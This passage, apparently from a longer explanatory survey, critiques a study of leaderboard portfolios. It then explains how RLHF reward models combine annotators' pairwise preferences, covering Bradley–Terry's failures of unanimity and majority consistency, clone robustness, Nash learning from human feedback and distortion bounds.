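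This result is much weaker than it appears, because a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the portfolio predicted it. If a portfolio contains a ranking with wide gaps between its models and the same ranking in reverse, one of the two will have predicted the winner of any battle with confidence. Two rankings could therefore cover every vote, even if users chose by tossing coins.

The portfolios in the study show signs of this problem. A group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking, but ranking 52 models requires estimating 51 score differences, so the fitted scores can be extreme. Raising the threshold from 65% to 95% increased the portfolio only from five rankings to seven. Seven rankings seem unlikely to predict almost every vote with 95% confidence unless the measure allows the right prediction to be chosen after the vote is known.

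Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair. About the same share would cancel if every user had the same 64% chance of choosing the better model in each pair, so this result needn't mean that users belong to conflicting groups.

They also chose portfolios of models and found that one set of six covered 39% of votes, while the global top six covered 21%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 16% in the first calculation and 11% in the second, so the 39% and 21% figures don't seem to be based on the same measure.

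A fair test would choose which ranking applies before looking at the winner, for example by the prompt's language, and then check that ranking's predictions on new votes. The study compared each group's ranking with the global one on that group's votes, but the group rankings had an advantage because they had been fitted to those same votes. In a fairer test, Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicted held-out votes much better than a single ranking did. So there is good evidence that different prompts need different rankings, but not that five rankings are enough.

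A portfolio is also useful only if people know which ranking to read. A Thai speaker can easily find a Thai ranking, but an English speaker whose tastes happen to match the Romanian ranking has no way to know that.

### When to use a representative list

A representative list is useful when more than one model can be chosen. A company may want four models in its app's menu, or a user may try a few before choosing. A model that 30% of people love can then be more valuable than a fourth model that appeals to the same majority as the first three. A single order is better when one model must serve everyone, or when a developer wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one.

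A ranking can't always put the best single model first and the best pair of models in its top two places. Suppose 49% of users rank three models L, M, R, another 49% rank them R, M, L, and the remaining 2% rank them M, L, R. M is the best single choice by majority rule because it beats each of the others by 51% to 49%. But the best pair is L and R, which includes the favourite of 98% of users. A ranking that starts with M includes the favourite of only 51% in its top two.

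*Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (2024) treats this loss of representation as necessary in many applications, because each longer list must keep the models already chosen. A website can avoid the loss by publishing a separate shortlist for each size. It should present each shortlist as unordered, since readers will otherwise assume the second model is better than the third.

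An operator can keep its existing ranking and still check whether the top five leave out a large group. Each panel member makes four comparisons to find their favourite of the five, then compares that favourite with each excluded model. If 28% of a 300-member panel preferred a particular excluded model to all five, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to show that the group is larger than the 20% limit.

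## Aggregating preferences into a reward model

Developers also use pairwise votes to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask human annotators to compare answers, fit a reward model to the annotators' choices, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When annotators disagree, the reward model combines their preferences into one ranking, as a leaderboard does. But nobody publishes this ranking, and a mistake in it can affect every answer the language model later writes.

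### From comparisons to scores for new answers

On a leaderboard, the candidates are AI models. For a reward model, they are answers to a prompt. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard method looks for the scores that minimise

$$-\sum \ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where the sum covers all the comparisons and $y^+$ is the answer that the annotator preferred to $y^-$. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood again, but with an important difference. A leaderboard gives each model its own score, while a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. It therefore calculates each score from the answer's features. These usually come from a language model that turns text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and fitting the reward model means choosing the weights.

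The scores then steer training. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives the ideal result of this trade-off:

$$\text{new probability of } y \;\propto\; \text{original probability of } y \times e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the scores influence the trained model. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and one scores 0.5 higher, which under Bradley–Terry means that 62% of people prefer it. The trained model gives that answer 62% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99.3% of the time when $\beta$ is 10. A small error in the scores can therefore greatly change what users see when $\beta$ is large.

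If the reward model could score each answer independently and every pair of answers were compared equally often, it would rank answers by Borda count, as Bradley–Terry does on a leaderboard. It would therefore respect unanimous preferences. When scores depend on shared features, the model can rank one answer above another even if every voter prefers the other.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

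*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduced a setting called linear social choice to study this problem. Each answer has known features, each voter ranks the answers by a weighted sum of those features, and the rule that combines their votes must also rank answers this way. This rules out many rankings. If length were the only feature, a linear score could favour long answers or short ones, but it could not rank medium-length answers first.

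They prove that Bradley–Terry can fail both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency in this setting. The theorem covers essentially any rule that minimises a convex loss, one whose penalty for a wrongly ordered pair grows at least in proportion to the gap in scores. The failures can occur even with every voter's complete ranking and the same number of votes on every pair, so collecting more data doesn't prevent them.

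Here is a small example with four answers and two features:

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 2.36 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.79 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| D | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.62 |

80% of voters give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other 20% care only about brevity and rank them D, C, B, A. Every voter prefers D to C, but when we fit a linear Bradley–Terry score to these votes, detail gets a weight of 0.28 and accuracy 0.05, which puts C above D.

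The majority's own weights would have produced the right order, but they would also have made the gap between A and C ten times the gap between A and B. Bradley–Terry favors similar gaps because 80% of voters prefer A in both cases. With only two weights to adjust, it achieves this by putting C and D in the wrong order, which adds little to the loss because they are so alike.

The counterexample in the paper works the same way. It has three widely spaced answers and a near-copy of each. Comparisons between the widely spaced answers largely determine the weights. One near-copy differs from its original in a way that every voter likes but that lowers its score under those weights. The published proof lists incorrect weights for one group of voters, but Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the error can be corrected without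 changing the result.

### A rule that respects unanimity

One possible remedy is to penalise the reward model only when it disagrees with a majority. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No linear rule that uses only the majority results can guarantee Pareto optimality. Sometimes the majorities fit a ranking that no linear score can produce, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. Majority results don't identify the unanimous pairs, so the rule may reverse a pair on which every voter agrees.

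Many developers already reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to a single majority label, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If each answer's score can be set independently, fitting Bradley–Terry to these labels gives the same ranking as Copeland's rule, which meets both requirements but ignores the size of each majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF meets pairwise majority consistency if one person labels each pair. But one person's vote may not match the majority of all users.

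To meet both requirements with a linear score, Ge and colleagues propose *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*:

1. Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority.
2. List the pairs on which all voters agree.
3. Put in first place the answer with the most majority wins, among those that a linear score could rank first without reversing a unanimous pair.
4. Fill each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed.

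In the example, this gives A, B, D, C. The rule also guarantees that an answer most voters rank first comes first, and that the winner stays first if it gains support. It needs only the majority results and the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings.

Other voting rules can lose their guarantees when the scores must be linear. Kemeny's rule, for example, normally respects unanimity, but if it may choose only among rankings that a linear score can produce, it sometimes reverses a pair that every voter ranks the same way. Adding unanimity as a condition fixes this, but the rule may then give two groups the same ranking separately and a different one when they are combined.

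Leximax Copeland also has the practical drawback that it returns only an order, while RLHF training uses the gaps between scores. Weights of 1 and 3 give the right order in the example, and so do weights of 1 and 30. But the gap between A and C is ten times the gap between A and B with the first set, and about 78 times with the second. The two sets would train the language model differently, so a developer would need some other way to set the gaps.

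### More flexible models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that these failures can also occur in reward models more flexible than a linear score, which is the simplest kind. For polynomial scores of any fixed degree $d$, they construct a failure with $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is four for a linear score, eight for a quadratic one and 112 for degree ten. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, if the size of the network's parameters is limited.

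These results also suggest that flexibility helps when the set of answers is fixed, because the known counterexamples need more answers as the reward model becomes more flexible. A network large enough to give every training answer its own score would avoid the problem on those answers, but not necessarily on new ones.

Hollender and Kraiczy are mainly interested in the case where the voters are written principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, which some developers use to train models. Three principles will often all favor the same answer, while thousands of annotators rarely will. It would be a clear mistake to give a higher score to an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

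To fix this, they propose choosing the comparisons more carefully. If the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly across all directions of the feature space, a linear score respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, even for answers outside the training data, though it can still violate pairwise majority consistency. In the example with four answers, the disputed pairs were between 9 and 32 times as far apart as C and D, which gave them far more influence over the weights. Real answers don't spread evenly through an embedding, so a developer could only approximate this condition by selecting or reweighting comparisons.

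### How often the failures occur

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear score is from meeting the requirements. They allow each answer $c$ an individual correction $\varepsilon_c$:

$$r(c) = \theta \cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c$$

Here $x_c$ contains the answer's features and $\theta$ the weights. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that makes the scores agree with every unanimous preference and with the majorities, after dropping some majorities if they form cycles. An answer that nobody has compared has no correction, so only the weights help score it. A second version therefore also penalises the weights for each preference they would get wrong without the corrections.

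The researchers tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements about a political question. For each trial they used 500 such groups, with 768 features for each statement. The table shows how many preferences the weights reversed on average:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All |
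|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| New method | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The new method was also faster, taking about 12 minutes instead of 50.

The improvement may be much smaller on new answers, because the researchers counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting. Each ranking of four statements gives three comparisons between neighbours, so 500 rankings give 1,500, only about twice the number of weights. With so many weights, a method that directly targets these preferences can fit many of them without learning anything that applies to other questions.

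The 2.2% figure is also hard to interpret, because five people may agree by chance. If 80% of the public prefers one statement to another, a random group of five will unanimously prefer it about a third of the time. The wider public may therefore be divided on some of the reversed preferences. The figure still shows that reversals happen on real data and were rare when all five people agreed.

### Near-duplicate answers

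Language models often word the same answer in many ways, so training data for reward models can contain even more near-duplicates than a leaderboard does. The number of versions depends on how the developer generated the answers, not on what people prefer.

Procaccia and colleagues define *robustness to approximate clones* using the distance between answers' features. For any tolerance $\delta$, there must be a distance $\varepsilon$ such that when a new answer is added within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one, the two answers' scores differ by at most $\delta$ and no existing answer's score changes by more than $\delta$. The definition assumes enough votes to know the true win rates, because otherwise the extra data could be a good reason for scores to change.

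Standard Bradley–Terry fails this test even when the new answer is an exact copy. In the paper's example, *a* beats *b* 64% of the time, *b* beats *c* 64% of the time, and *c* beats *a* 55% of the time. These are the average win rates, counting each answer as winning half the time against itself:

| Answer | Before | With a copy of *c* | With a copy of *c*, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 53% | 51% | 53% |
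| *b* | 50% | 53.5% | 50% |
| *c* | 47% | 48% | 47% |

The copy gives *b* another opponent that it beats easily, which puts *b* ahead of *a*. In the last column, *a* and *b* each have a weight of one third, and *c* and its copy share the remaining third, which restores the original averages.

The proposed repair builds such weights into the likelihood. If $w(y)$ is the weight of answer $y$ and $p(y \succ z)$ is the share of votes that $y$ wins against $z$, the method minimises

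$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,p(y \succ z)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

The last term penalizes large scores. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Suppose the possible answers fill a square and the data contain answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If we add a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 2.5% and the copy gets 39.5%. The other two weights fall to 34% and 24%. The third answer and its copy together have 42%, which would approach 37.5% if the copy were closer to the original.

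Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's scores change only gradually as an answer's features change. Under this assumption, people should split almost evenly between two nearly identical answers. The assumption fails in the earlier example, where everyone chose D over the very similar C, and Arena users choose between related models more decisively than the models' scores predict. The assumption could fail badly if an embedding placed a correct medical dose very close to a dangerous one. The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance and what counts as a possible answer.

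To test the method, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

One dataset had 1,000 comparisons among these three topics. The other had 1,000 comparisons that also included "restaurants", a fourth topic nearly identical to food. The researchers fitted small neural networks to each dataset 20 times. Standard training ranked romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second. With the weighted method, the average scores barely changed between the two datasets.

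The reversal follows from how Procaccia and colleagues set up the annotators. If each type always follows its tastes, romance wins 55% of its comparisons with the other two topics and art wins 50%. Treating restaurants as a copy of food lowers romance to 50% and raises art to 57%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the repair works in a case designed to require it. As they point out, it doesn't show how often ordinary training data cause such reversals.

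### Nash learning from human feedback

The win rates in the Paris example form a cycle, which no single score per answer can represent. Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. The developer still trains a model on comparisons, but this model predicts which of two answers people will prefer instead of scoring each answer separately. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the next step as a game between two language models, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Each writes an answer, and the payoff to $\pi$ is the probability that people prefer its answer. Training looks for

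$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For one prompt with a fixed set of answers, the solution is the maximal lottery. In the earlier cycle with 100 voters, A would be the most common answer. With Bradley–Terry scores, strong training would instead make the language model give B almost every time.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that the link with maximal lotteries also holds when some annotators are indifferent, provided they are equally likely to vote for either answer. Their votes then favour neither answer on average. Developers can show the two answers in random order so that a habit of choosing the first one cancels out.

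A language model can write too many answers to list, so developers can't calculate the lottery directly. They approximate it by training the model against earlier versions of itself. As in RLHF, they usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, under its assumptions, the game has an equilibrium that always gives the same answer if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other by majority. Otherwise, the ideal solution mixes several answers. If very many voters ranked the answers at random, the chance of having no Condorcet winner would be 9% with three answers, 49% with ten and 76% with thirty, though real voters agree more than random ones.

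Nash learning therefore doesn't represent every kind of disagreement. If 51% of people prefer one answer to each alternative, the ideal solution without a penalty gives that answer every time, and the other 49% never get the one they want. A stronger penalty would preserve more variety, but that variety would come from the original model and might not match people's preferences. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) cites a proof by Korkmaz that the standard penalty also makes the method approximately strategy-proof, but says such guarantees don't hold for every penalty.

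Adding an exact copy of an answer leaves the total probability of the other answers unchanged, but adding a slightly better version can reduce it to zero. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always picks A. If a small rewording of B beats both A and the original B by the same margin, the lottery always picks the reworded answer.

### How much average satisfaction a method can lose

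A developer might want the reward model to reflect people's average satisfaction with each answer. Comparisons don't contain enough information for this, because they show which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Procaccia and colleagues prove it with just two answers and two equally common types of annotator. Here are two populations that produce the same votes:

| | First half of annotators | Second half | Votes for B | Average lead of B |
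|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | B leads by 0.69 | B leads by 0.69 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Population 2 | B leads by 6.91 | A leads by 0.69 | 67% | 3.11 |

The leads are differences in Bradley–Terry scores. In the second population, the first group chooses B 99.9% of the time and the second group 33.4%, for an average of 67%. If the first group liked B even more, the average lead could grow without limit while the votes stayed the same. Any method must return the same scores for both populations, so it will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

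A method that doesn't recover the average exactly might still choose reasonably good answers. *Distortion* measures how far short of the best choice it can fall. Each person's satisfaction with an answer is a number from 0 to 1. Distortion is the highest average satisfaction that any choice of answers could achieve, divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst population that fits the votes. A distortion of 5 means that average satisfaction in that population could have been five times as high.

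The results depend on how reliably annotators notice differences. If an annotator's satisfaction with two answers differs by $t$, they choose the better one with probability $\sigma(\eta t)$, so a higher $\eta$ means more reliable choices. For example, suppose $\eta = 10$ and there are two answers, A and B. For 10% of annotators, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, while for the other 90%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.0225. The larger group chooses B only 55.6% of the time, but this still gives B 50.04% of all votes. Bradley–Terry and Nash learning without a penalty therefore both choose B, even though its average satisfaction is 0.02, about a fifth of A's 0.1.

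*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* sets out general bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025. They apply when $\eta$ is large and each annotator makes one comparison:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry without a penalty | At least about $\eta$, at most a multiple of $\eta^2$ |
| Nash learning | At most about $\eta/2$ |
| Any method | At least about $\eta/2$ |

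Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee, and the worst case for Bradley–Terry is at least twice as bad. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee if we compare it only with models that stay as close to the original. But the bound is still weak. It grows as annotators become more reliable, because their votes then reveal less about how strongly they prefer an answer. People who barely prefer one answer sometimes choose the other, and if they never did, their votes would look the same as those of people with a strong preference.

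As with leaderboards, asking each person more than once would help. The same survey describes results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### What the theorems mean for trained models

The theorems prove that failures exist for some voters and answers, but not that they are common. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that RLHF has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

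The reversals may also do little harm. In the example with four answers, C scored only 0.05 above D. If both were equally likely before training, a model would give C about 1.05 times as often as D with $\beta = 1$, and about 1.7 times as often with $\beta = 10$. In the known counterexamples, the reversed answers always have similar features, so users might hardly notice which one they get. The danger is greater when a small difference in features matters a lot to people, as with the medical dose.

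There is little evidence on how these reward models affect the language models trained with them. Nasipuri and colleagues tested linear scores, and Procaccia and colleagues tested small networks on one prompt with simulated annotators, but neither study used the resulting scores to train a language model. This matters because a reward model can meet all the requirements and still lead to a language model that doesn't. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that small implementation choices can determine whether a reinforcement learning algorithm converges. Two language models trained with different reward models might therefore differ for reasons unrelated to how those reward models combine preferences.

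A more informative experiment would start with a set of prompts where many people have compared the same pairs of answers. Researchers could fit several reward models to some of the prompts and use the rest to check how often each one reverses a near-unanimous preference. They could then add paraphrases of existing answers to the training data and refit the reward models to see which scores change. Finally, they could train a language model with each reward model and ask new people to compare the results. If people couldn't tell the trained models apart, developers would have little reason to replace Bradley–Terry. The researchers should also report results for each group of people, because the average win rate alone could hide some groups' consistent preference for one of the alternatives.
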